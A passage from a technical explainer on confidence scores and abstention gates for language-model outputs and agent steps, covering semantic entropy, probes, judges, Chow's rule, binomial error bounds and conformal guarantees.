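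On TruthfulQA, P(True) was weak for some models and harmful for others. TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.36 is well below chance, which means wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones. For Qwen 1.5B, phrasing the check as an audit raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.62. The sum of log-probabilities, which needs no second call, beat P(True) for every model on this benchmark.

The comparison with the sum is imperfect because the average and the sum can select different options, so some of the sum's advantage in selective risk may come from choosing better answers. Phalod suggests that a model may detect shaky reasoning yet miss a fluent falsehood, but offers this only as an interpretation, since the two benchmarks differ in several ways. A team considering self-verification should first test it on its own task against both the summed and the average log-probability.

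### Agreement among samples

Another signal, which requires only the model's text output, is whether the answers agree when the model runs several times on the same input with some randomness in token choice. The simplest version is the share of samples that match the delivered answer, but models often phrase the same answer differently. *Semantic entropy* therefore groups the samples by meaning before measuring their spread. Kuhn and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues (2024) applied it to hallucinations in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*.

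A language model or a smaller classifier compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same cluster only if each implies the other. If n_c of the M samples fall in cluster c, then p_c = n_c/M and

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Low entropy means high confidence, so the gate uses −H as its score.

Suppose a shop's assistant is asked how long a customer has to return a coat, and five samples read "30 days", "thirty days", "You have 30 days", "14 days" and "two weeks". They form two clusters, with three samples and two:

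H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.306 + 0.367 = 0.673

If four samples had meant 30 days and one 14 days, H would be 0.500, and if all five had agreed, it would be zero. Comparing the strings instead of their meanings would give five different answers and the maximum H, ln 5, or 1.609.

Five samples can split into clusters in only seven ways, so the entropy score has only seven possible values, which leaves few places to set the gate's threshold. Ten samples allow at most 42 values. Entropy also describes the samples, not the answer the user receives, which Zhang and colleagues generate separately, without randomness. If that answer were "14 days", the entropy would still be 0.673, although only two of the five samples support it. The share of samples matching the answer would be 0.4 instead of 0.6, so this simpler measure does distinguish the two cases.

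Sampling can be worth the extra computation. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison with TruthRL, 59% of abstentions fell on wrong answers when the signal was average log-probability, 75% when it was P(True), and 85% when it was semantic entropy over ten samples. Sampling showed no such advantage in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, which tested how well each signal separated maths problems a 4-billion-parameter model could solve from those it couldn't. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement among five samples scored 0.78, the lowest token probability in a single answer 0.76, and semantic entropy 0.75.

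### Errors that repeat in every sample

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, all the samples form one cluster and the entropy is zero, which corresponds to the highest possible confidence. The high-certainty hallucinations described in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and *HACK* can follow this pattern.

Drawing more samples does not solve the problem, because it gives a more precise estimate of what the model tends to answer but no information about whether that answer is true. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer with 95% probability on each draw and the correct answer otherwise. Five independent samples will all repeat the error 77% of the time. As the number of samples grows, the entropy settles at about 0.2 nats, which still indicates high confidence.

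Repeated errors therefore limit how far a stricter threshold can lower selective risk. If 400 of 1,000 questions get the same answer in every sample and 20 of those answers are wrong, even the strictest threshold accepts all 400 and has a selective risk of 5%. A team that needs 1% can't reach it with sample agreement alone.

Some of Zhang and colleagues' results look like such a floor. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was wrong about two-thirds of the time without a gate. When a semantic-entropy gate accepted only the most confident 14.7% of answers, 19.8% of them were wrong. After further training for accuracy, the model answered more questions correctly overall, but the error rate at that coverage rose to 36.9%, possibly because the training made the samples more alike, including the wrong ones. This was the largest rise in the nine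 settings compared at these coverage levels, and the average rise for semantic entropy was 0.9 points. With a probe on the model's hidden states, fitted again after the training, the error rate fell from 28.2% to 23.8%.

P(True) and stated confidence have much the same weakness, because the model that made the error also judges it. To catch an error that the model keeps repeating, a signal needs information from outside the model's answers, such as graded examples, a source document, a different model or the result of running the code.

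### Probes and judges

A *probe* predicts correctness from a model's internal activations, like the small network that Rabanser and Papernot recommend. Alves and Vermeersch took the 2,304 numbers in the model's final layer at the last token of its output and standardised them to give a vector z. They then computed

p = σ(w · z + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights w and the constant b were learned from about 75,000 graded answers, while the language model itself stayed unchanged. Fitting took less than two minutes once the activations had been stored.

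A probe trained on a model's activations may need few labels. Subramani and colleagues trained such probes on several models, using random forests, which combine many decision trees. For tool calls by one 12-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on 25 graded examples gave a better signal than recalibrated token probabilities fitted on 1,000. The researchers measured how useful the gate's decisions were, averaged over all levels of risk, where 1 is perfect. If a model is right half the time, giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.75, so small differences matter. Averaged over six models, the best activation-based signal scored 0.88 on tool calls, against 0.78 for recalibrated token probabilities. The scores were 0.83 and 0.79 on multiple-choice questions, and 0.78 and 0.77 on summaries. A summary counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference, which may have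 given the probe little to learn from.

Running a probe takes almost no time. In one test with a 30-billion-parameter model, generating a tool call took 15.75 seconds and scoring it took 0.00007 seconds. Maintaining a probe takes more work, because it fits only one version of one model and needs refitting whenever the model changes. It also learns the grader's mistakes as well as the model's.

For closed models, Alves and Vermeersch trained classifiers on the text alone. An encoder turned the passage, question and answer into vectors, and a classifier used these to predict whether the answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.80, the same as for token log-probability.

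A *judge* is a separate model call that reads the question and the answer and returns a verdict or a probability. It works through any API, and a judge built on a different model can bring different knowledge. But judges make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compared human grades of 300 answers with grades from five language models that had the reference answers. Four of the models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each passed 8 to 21 answers that people had not accepted as correct. The fifth, gpt-oss-20b, passed only one such answer but rejected 25 correct ones. A judge in a live gate has a harder task because it has no reference answer.

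### How much each signal can automate

Alves and Vermeersch set a target accuracy for the accepted answers and measured the coverage each signal could reach. They also included Laya, a small open model built to return the probability of a yes-or-no answer instead of text.

| Signal | AUROC | ECE | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Coverage at 95% | Coverage at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.88 | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
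| Text classifier (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Token log-probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Judge prompt | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At the 95% target, the probe can automate about 620 of every 1,000 answers, of which 31 are silent failures. The other 380 go to a person. About 216 of these are false stops, but 43% are wrong, compared with 19% of the whole workload.

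The judge prompt and stated confidence are among the best-calibrated signals in the table, yet almost no answers can be automated with them because their scores take so few distinct values, a problem Alves and Vermeersch call *score collapse*. Across 10,705 answers, stated confidence took only 8 different values and the judge only 13, with most answers at a single value. The gate has to accept or reject tied answers together, as with histogram binning. The judge's strictest useful threshold accepts about 50 answers, and the next one down adds a block with so many errors that accuracy falls below 90%, so the judge's coverage is 0.5% at all three targets.

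Collapsed scores can have a low ECE because they cluster near the model's average accuracy, like the constant score of 0.6 in the ten-answer example. The problem shows up in a measure called *resolution*, which sorts the answers into bins by score and takes the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy. For a model that is right 81% of the time, a perfect signal would have a resolution of about 0.154. The probe had 0.064, the judge 0.029 and stated confidence 0.012. The probe's high ECE was easy to fix, since rescaling its scores without reordering the answers reduced it from 0.22 to 0.006.

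Collapse explains only part of the problem. Laya's scores were well calibrated and spread over a continuous range, but too many of its highest-scored answers were wrong, so it could automate only 0.2% of answers at the 95% accuracy target. Token log-probability and the random forest had the same AUROC but different coverage at 95%, because AUROC measures the whole ranking, while coverage at a strict accuracy target depends on the highest-ranked answers.

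These results come from one small model and almost entirely from one dataset. Only 164 answers were to TruthfulQA questions, and on those the judge's AUROC was 0.66 and the probe's 0.62, with too much uncertainty to rank them. The judge was the same 2-billion-parameter model that had written the answers, so a stronger judge might do much better. The probe and the text classifiers had trained on tens of thousands of graded answers to similar questions, while the other signals had no training for the task. The probe's coverage was much lower on other datasets. The study did not test P(True) or agreement among samples. Both authors work for Egen AI, a consulting company that funded the research, and they have not published their code.

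The low scores for stated confidence and the judge may therefore be specific to this model, although moving Şenol's threshold between 0.5 and 0.8 also had almost no effect on much larger models. Counting the distinct values a signal takes across a few hundred outputs quickly shows whether it has collapsed to just a few.

### Training the model to abstain

The alternative to a gate is to train the model itself to abstain, as TruthRL does. Its reward is +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for an abstention.

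In theory, the abstention reward r sets a confidence threshold. If the chance of a correct answer is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the model should answer only when p > (1 + r)/2. Raising r from −0.5 to 0.5 should therefore raise the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75, but for the Qwen model on Natural Questions, it lowered coverage only from 51.7% to 47.0%. In another series of training runs, coverage was nearly complete at r = −1, where abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer. Coverage dropped sharply at r = −0.9 and then changed little as r rose further, so there is no obvious setting for a coverage between those two levels.

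Adding a gate to the trained model can withhold more answers, but it can't restore coverage, because the model has produced no candidate answer for the questions it declined.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two training methods besides TruthRL, and both had higher selective risk on average than a gate on the same starting model. R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to state with its answer whether it is sure, had a mean selective risk of 29.0%, against 23.6% for a semantic entropy gate at the same coverage. UCPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training, had 32.0%, against 24.6% for the gate. Training the model for accuracy before adding the gate lowered risk further in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.6 percentage points on average.

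Training can also improve the confidence score and leave the decision to an adjustable threshold. Zhang and colleagues point to two examples from 2026. Luo and colleagues optimise selective performance directly in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, and Damani and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train calibrated confidence in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. One way to reward calibration is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to (1 − q)² when an answer is correct and q² when it is wrong, where q is the stated confidence. If the chance of being correct is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p. If some questions are easier than others, stating the average accuracy as the confidence for every answer does not minimise the penalty, so the penalty also rewards discrimination. Zhang and colleagues did not include either method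 in their comparison.

Any training of this kind can damage the model's ability to do its job. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* reports experiments in which models learned to choose between solving a problem and delegating it before attempting an answer. Fine-tuning on bare "solve" or "delegate" labels reduced the models' performance to an average of 34% of its original level in maths and 20% in science, while reinforcement learning preserved nearly all of it. For the 4-billion-parameter model in maths, the decisions it learned through reinforcement learning were slightly better than those from five-sample agreement (0.80 against 0.78) and took about 151 tokens per question. This method suits a system that sends hard questions to a stronger model, but the choice is binary, so there is no threshold to adjust.

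### Access, cost and blind spots

If hidden states and graded answers are available, a probe is a good first choice. If token probabilities are available but hidden states are not, the log-probability of the answer tokens is the baseline that any signal that needs more compute should beat. If only text is available, agreement among samples is better supported by evidence than stated confidence, provided that the model repeats the same wrong answer across samples rarely enough for the task.

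| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | Probability of each token | Almost none | Fluent falsehoods; distorted by length and by tokens outside the answer |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens, or several calls in elaborate versions | Differences between answers that get the same score |
| P(True) | Probability of the next token | One short call | Falsehoods that the same model rates as true; sensitive to wording |
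| Agreement or semantic entropy | Text, plus a way to compare meanings | Typically five to ten more answers, plus comparisons | Errors that repeat in every sample |
| Linear probe | Hidden states and graded answers | Almost none after fitting | Inputs unlike its training data; needs refitting when the model changes |
| Text classifier | Text and graded answers | One pass through a small encoder | Errors among its highest scores; inputs unlike its training data |
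| Judge model | Text | One call | Errors the judge shares with the model; coarse scores |

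## Setting the threshold from costs and from an error limit

After choosing a confidence signal, a team needs to set the gate's threshold. If it knows the cost of an error and the cost of an abstention, it can calculate the threshold directly. When nobody can estimate the cost of an error, the team usually starts with a limit on selective risk, such as "at most 1% of delivered answers may be wrong". It can then use labelled data to find thresholds that meet the limit with a stated probability.

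### The threshold that costs least

Let p be the probability that an output is correct, C_err the cost of delivering a wrong output and C_abs the cost of abstaining. Accepting the output costs (1 − p) · C_err on average, because only a wrong output does harm. Abstaining costs C_abs either way. The gate should therefore accept when

(1 − p) · C_err ≤ C_abs, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − C_abs/C_err.

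This is Chow's rule, from his 1970 work on the reject option. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) trace the idea to Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition.

If a wrong refund costs a company 200 and a human review costs 10, the threshold is 1 − 10/200, or 0.95. An output with p = 0.97 has an expected error cost of 6, so accepting it is cheaper than reviewing it. At p = 0.90 the expected error cost is 20, so the review is cheaper. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a review cost as much as an error, the threshold would be zero and the gate would accept every output.

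This version assumes that a stop costs the same whether the output was right or wrong, and that the reviewer fixes every error. Subramani and colleagues give a formula without these assumptions. Let A be the saving from stopping a wrong output instead of accepting it, and B the saving from accepting a correct output instead of stopping it. Then

τ = A/(A + B).

In the refund case, A is 200 − 10 = 190 and B is 10, so the threshold is again 0.95. If the reviewer misses one error in five, a stopped error costs 10 + 0.2 × 200 = 50, so A falls to 150 and the threshold to about 0.94. If the reviewer is perfect but every false stop also delays a customer at a cost of 20, B rises to 30 and the threshold is about 0.86.

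At the original prices, the gate from the 1,000-case table costs 14,200, with 12,000 for its 60 silent failures and 2,200 for its 220 stops. Without a gate, the 200 errors would cost 40,000, but having a person review all 1,000 outputs would cost only 10,000. The gate accepts too much, because an accepted output has a 7.7% chance of being wrong, which costs 15.4 on average, while reviewing it would cost 10.

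Calibration made no difference to the risk–coverage curve, but it matters here because the formula uses the score as the actual probability that an output is correct. Subramani and colleagues describe a signal that scores every correct output 0.75 and every wrong one 0.25. This signal separates correct outputs from wrong ones perfectly, but a threshold of 0.9 would stop every output.

The usual remedy is to rescale the score on labelled data. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, did this for the P(True) score of Qwen3-14B, an open model. They took the difference z between the raw scores for "True" and "False", then used 500 graded answers to fit two constants, α and β, in

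p̂ = σ(αz + β),

where σ is the same function as in the linear probe. With invented values of α = 0.5 and β = −1, a raw P(True) of 0.95 becomes a calibrated probability of only 0.62. To reach a calibrated 0.95, the raw score has to be about 0.9996. The rescaling serves only to put the threshold in the right place.

### Scores that reward guessing

A model taking a test faces the same choice between answering and abstaining, and most tests use scoring rules that reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a model with probability p of being correct earns p points on average by answering and none by abstaining. Even a random guess at somebody's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know".

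*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Training can create the same incentive to guess. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) observes that rewards based only on correctness do not penalise guessing and often make calibration worse.

Kalai and colleagues propose a test that states a confidence threshold t in its instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

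p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p > t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

This is Chow's rule in points instead of money. Compared with a review, accepting a correct refund saves 10 and accepting a wrong one loses 190. The loss is 19 times the gain, which matches the penalty at t = 0.95.

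The choice of t can reverse a ranking. Here are the scores for the model in the 1,000-case table, with and without its gate.

| Threshold t | Penalty per wrong answer | No gate (800 right, 200 wrong) | With gate (720 right, 60 wrong) | Abstain on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 800 | 720 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 600 | 660 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 200 | 540 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1,000 | 180 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 19 | −3,000 | −420 | 0 |

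Under ordinary scoring (the first row), the model without a gate would rank first on a leaderboard. At t = 0.95, both versions score worse than a program that always refuses, just as reviewing everything was cheapest in the refund case. A system scores above zero only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is higher than t.

### Leaving the decision to the model

If models followed such instructions, an engineer could state the penalty in the prompt instead of building a gate. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) tested ten models without retraining them, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a loss of λ points for an error, and asked for a confidence level. λ ranged from 0.1 to 100. At λ = 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99%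 sure.

The models kept answering nearly everything. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, their abstention rate and stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose a thousandfold. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to abstain had almost no effect.

Wang and colleagues ignored the models' own decisions about whether to answer and applied the threshold λ/(1 + λ) to their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised every model's score for penalties of 10 or more. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from −0.517 to −0.169, with points divided by 1 + λ to make different penalties comparable. All ten models still scored below the zero they would have earned by abstaining on every question. Many of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers passed even a strict threshold because its stated confidence, which averaged 0.89, was badly miscalibrated. GPT-5-nano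 improved from −0.274 to zero on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only because the rule withheld nearly all its answers.

Most of these were the smaller or cheaper models of their families, and each run on Humanity's Last Exam used only 128 questions. Larger models may respond more to changes in t. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites a later case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models did abstain more as t rose. All four still scored worse than always abstaining at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9.

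Moon's experiments show how easily evaluators can mistake a model's response to wording for a response to risk. The experiments cover twelve versions, saved at different stages of training, of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding one line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, a version gave contradictory responses to up to 40% of its questions, such as abstaining at a low threshold but answering at a higher one.

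Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In another test, Moon's prompt supplied both the threshold and the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so the models only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037.

The model should therefore supply an answer and a confidence signal, and a gate written in ordinary code should compare that signal with the threshold. Code can't make a weak signal more reliable, but it ensures that raising the threshold never increases the number of accepted answers.

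Terven and colleagues compared this arrangement with using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B to answer or abstain at a stated threshold. The training variations they tried gave no consistent gain. They also trained a separate scorer on 8,000 graded answers. At thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, average coverage on the trivia questions in TriviaQA rose from 20.2% with calibrated P(True) to 30.9% with the scorer, while the error rate among answered questions fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. A better source of calibrated scores can let a model answer more questions with a lower error rate at the same thresholds.

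### A limit that holds with stated probability

The costs of errors and needless abstentions can be hard to state, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's example of a self-driving system that must decide when to hand control to the driver. A company may also have promised its customers a maximum error rate. In either case, the engineer sets a limit r* on selective risk and looks for the most permissive threshold that meets it.

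This limit can lead to a different threshold from Chow's rule, because selective risk is an average over accepted outputs, whereas Chow's rule applies to each output separately. Suppose 400 outputs have p = 0.99 and 100 have p = 0.90. Accepting all 500 gives 14 expected errors, a selective risk of 2.8%, which is well within a 5% limit. But at the refund prices, the 100 outputs with p = 0.90 cost 2,000 in expected errors if accepted and 1,000 if reviewed, so a gate that meets the error limit can still waste money.

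To check a limit, the engineer runs the gate on labelled examples that played no part in building the model or the signal. If the gate accepts n of them and k are wrong, k/n estimates the selective risk, but the true figure may be higher. Geifman and El-Yaniv use an exact binomial upper bound, which is the value b that solves

Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. The solution is the value of b at which this probability equals δ. If δ is 0.05, the bound falls below the true error rate in at most 5% of calibration samples.

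With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. For 300 accepted answers and δ = 0.05, b is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%, so 300 answers without an error are just enough to support a claim of "at most 1% wrong". With 3 errors in 300, the observed rate is 1% but the bound is about 2.6%. The 1,000-case table has 60 errors among 780 accepted outputs, which gives an observed rate of 7.7% and a bound of about 9.4%.

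The table gives the smallest number of accepted, labelled answers that can support each limit at 95% confidence.

| Limit on selective risk | Answers needed with no errors | Answers needed with 3 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 153 |
| 2% | 149 | 386 |
| 1% | 299 | 773 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,752 |

If no errors are observed, the number of labelled accepted answers required is roughly three divided by the limit, so a limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many. Far more are required when the system's error rate is only slightly below the limit. At an observed error rate of 0.5%, supporting a 1% limit takes about 1,180 accepted answers, with 6 errors among them. Only accepted answers count, so at 78% coverage an engineer needs about 384 labelled examples to obtain 299 accepted ones.

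The choice of bound also matters. The simpler Hoeffding bound adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate. For 300 answers with no errors, it gives an upper bound of 7.1% instead of 1%.

### Correcting for the search

These figures hold for one threshold chosen before anyone sees the labels. An engineer who tries many thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes is likely to favour one that passed by luck. If each of ten bounds has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 50%.

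The simplest correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. Geifman and El-Yaniv keep that number small with a binary search. Their procedure sorts m labelled examples by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. If the bound is below r*, it moves to a more permissive threshold, and otherwise to a stricter one. The search needs about log₂ m steps, so each bound uses δ/⌈log₂ m⌉.

With 1,000 labelled examples there are ten steps, and each bound uses δ = 0.005. The bound for no errors in 300 rises from 1.0% to 1.8%, and the bound for 3 errors rises from 2.6% to 3.6%. Testing 1,000 thresholds separately would raise the bound for no errors to 3.2%.

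Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on image classifiers, with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, with about 5,000 calibration images and a 1% error limit, coverage on fresh images was 78.6%, and 0.92% of the accepted labels were wrong. On the harder CIFAR-100, coverage was only 21% with a 2% limit. The error rate on fresh images stayed below the calculated bound in every test.

The proof is not fully rigorous, however, because it treats each threshold as fixed even though the search chooses later thresholds from earlier results on the same labels. Fixing a short list of thresholds beforehand avoids the problem. Better still, an engineer can avoid the need for any correction by choosing one threshold on one labelled set, perhaps by Chow's rule, and checking it on another.

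*Learn-then-Test*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests the hypothesis that each candidate threshold's risk exceeds the limit. The engineer may use a threshold only if a test on the labelled data rejects that hypothesis, after a correction that keeps the chance of any false rejection at or below δ. One such correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates.

A second correction, *fixed-sequence testing*, uses the full δ for each test instead of dividing it. The engineer orders the thresholds beforehand, usually from strictest to most permissive, tests them in that order and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a threshold whose true risk is above the limit only if it passes the first such threshold in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most δ.

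A very strict starting threshold accepts too few answers to show that the error rate is within the limit. With 20 accepted answers and no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 14%, so the first test of a 5% limit would fail and the procedure would stop. For a 5% limit, the sequence should start at a threshold that will accept at least 59 labelled answers.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) apply the same ideas to language models with a method called CIC. Their theorem covers a list of K thresholds fixed beforehand. For each one, CIC computes an upper bound at δ/K, then picks the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the limit. If none qualifies, CIC reports that the limit is unattainable.

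The algorithm Dong and Shinnou print is different: it tries every score in the calibration data, uses the full δ each time, and continues after a failure. They justify the undivided δ by fixed-sequence testing, but that method has to stop at the first failure. Here it would typically stop at the first threshold, which accepts a single answer, because the 95% bound on the error rate is then at least 95%. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the printed algorithm, and a team that needs the guarantee should implement the version with δ/K.

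The experiments tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, used semantic entropy as the signal, and randomly split each dataset into calibration and test halves 100 times. On TriviaQA with a 5% error limit, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 71.6% coverage, and 4.2% of its accepted answers were wrong on average. The exact binomial bound was much more useful than Hoeffding's. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, it yielded a threshold in 96 of the 100 splits, while Hoeffding's yielded none.

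When a procedure rarely finds a threshold, the ones it does find deserve suspicion. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the exact bound gave a threshold for the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model in only 14 of the 100 divisions at the 5% limit, and the average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%. This can happen even with a valid guarantee, because the guarantee limits how often the whole procedure returns a bad threshold. If the procedure seldom returns a threshold, a large share of those it does return can be bad.

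### Errors among all inputs and errors among accepted outputs

*Conformal prediction*, a popular way to attach guarantees to a model, uses labelled calibration data to turn the model's scores into a set of possible answers for each input. Its ordinary guarantee applies to these sets rather than to single answers. For α = 5%, the sets contain the right answer with a probability of at least 95%. This guarantee is *marginal*, meaning that it averages over all inputs.

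A gate that accepts an output when the set contains only one answer can have a selective risk far above 5%, even if the sets have a 95% guarantee. Suppose 200 of 1,000 inputs get a single answer and the other 800 get long lists. The guarantee allows 50 of the 1,000 sets to miss the right answer. If the long lists always include it, all 50 misses can fall among the 200 accepted outputs, and the selective risk is 25%.

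Versions of the method designed for abstention can have the same gap. Terven and colleagues point out that conformal abstention limits the probability that the system releases a wrong answer, which differs from the error rate among released answers. The first quantity is coverage multiplied by selective risk, as in the earlier 6% and 7.7%. A marginal limit α therefore ensures only that

selective risk ≤ α/coverage.

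To ensure a selective risk of 5% at 40% coverage, the marginal limit has to be 2%.

A marginal limit does suit an operator who cares about the total number of silent failures in a day's traffic. A person or program that acts on a particular answer needs the selective limit, which the binomial methods provide. (An agent that depends on many accepted outputs in a row needs a stricter limit for each of them.)

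The selective limit applies to the average error rate over all accepted outputs. If 5% of them belong to a rare category with a 20% error rate, that category adds only one percentage point to the average. An engineer who needs a limit for that category has to label the number of accepted examples given in the table of sample sizes, all from that category.

### What the calibration data must share with future data

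All these guarantees require future data to resemble the calibration data. The technical condition is *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration cases and a future case are equally probable in any order. Dong and Shinnou note that the model and its sampling settings must also stay the same. The binomial bound also assumes that the cases are independent draws, so 300 questions about the same six documents may carry much less information than 300 questions from separate customers.

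Chow's rule also requires the calibration questions to resemble the ones the system will answer, because a score calibrated on one kind of question may be overconfident on another. Terven and colleagues calibrated a scorer on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, where it did worse than always abstaining.

The labels also have to measure the error that matters in use. For TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference reached 0.6. Their limit applies to that criterion, which an answer with the wrong year in an otherwise matching sentence might well meet. If 2% of accepted answers are wrong but the grader marks them correct, the true error rate can be about 3% under a certified limit of 1%, however many answers the grader has labelled.

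## Gating the steps of an agent

An agent may take dozens of steps to book a trip or repair a program, and a gate can check each one. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each independently correct with 98% probability, and one wrong step makes the final result wrong. Without a gate, all 20 steps are correct in 67% of runs (0.98²⁰), and the other 33% end silently wrong.

Now add a gate that stops 70% of wrong steps and 5% of correct ones. Each step is

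- correct and accepted with probability 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931
- wrong and accepted with probability 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006
- stopped with probability 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.063.

If a stop ends the run, a run finishes only when the gate accepts all 20 steps, which happens in 27% of runs (0.937²⁰). In 24% of runs (0.931²⁰), the run finishes with every step correct, and the remaining 3% finish with a silent error. If somebody resolves every stop correctly and the run continues, a run goes wrong only when the gate accepts an error, so 89% of runs (0.994²⁰) finish correctly, with an average of 20 × 0.063 = 1.26 stops per run.

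| | Finished correctly | Finished silently wrong | Ended by a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Gate, every stop ends the run | 24% | 3% | 73% |
| Gate, every stop resolved correctly | 89% | 11% | 0% |

The 3% figure is low mainly because so few runs finish. Of those that do, 12% are wrong, about the same as with recovery.

Most of the stops are false, since an average run has 1.26 stops and 0.98 of them fall on correct steps. With a 5% false-stop rate per step, the gate interrupts 64% of the 20-step runs in which the agent makes no mistake. To interrupt only 5% of those runs, it would have to stop no more than 0.26% of correct steps.

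### Dividing an error limit over the steps

Suppose a company will tolerate silent errors in at most 1% of runs. The simplest way to meet this limit is to allow each of the 20 steps a 0.05% chance of an accepted error. This works because of the *union bound*: the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, however the errors depend on one another. A risk of α at each step can therefore reach Tα over T steps. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) call the union bound the strongest general guarantee available without a model of how the errors depend on one another.

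The gate in the example lets an error through on 0.6% of steps. To reach 0.05%, it would have to catch 97.5% of wrong steps instead of 70%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.05% would take about 6,000 accepted, labelled steps without an error.

Certifying whole runs is often easier. Certifying a 1% error limit on finished runs takes 299 independent runs with no errors. These runs contain about the same number of steps, but each run needs only one label, and nobody has to decide whether step 7 was correct on its own. Lin and colleagues likewise suggest fitting a calibrator to whole runs when there are enough labels. Step limits remain useful when one step can do lasting damage, and they need not be equal as long as they add up to 1%.

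### What dependence between steps changes

Each step of an agent builds on earlier ones, so errors are rarely independent. If two steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, the probability that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin flip. Two steps each succeed half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for both. If both succeed only on heads, the run succeeds half the time. If one succeeds only on heads and the other only on tails, the run never succeeds. Multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25 in either case, so calibrating every step doesn't ensure that the product is calibrated for the run.

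In the 20-step example, dependence could put the share of wrong runs anywhere between 2%, if all the errors fall in the same runs, and 40%, if no run contains more than one. Lin and colleagues found positive dependence for both models they tested on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. Beyond the first few steps, the product of the steps' average success rates underestimated how often a run was still free of errors. Overconfidence has the opposite effect. In the study's shorter chains of questions, the product of the models' stated confidences overestimated success.

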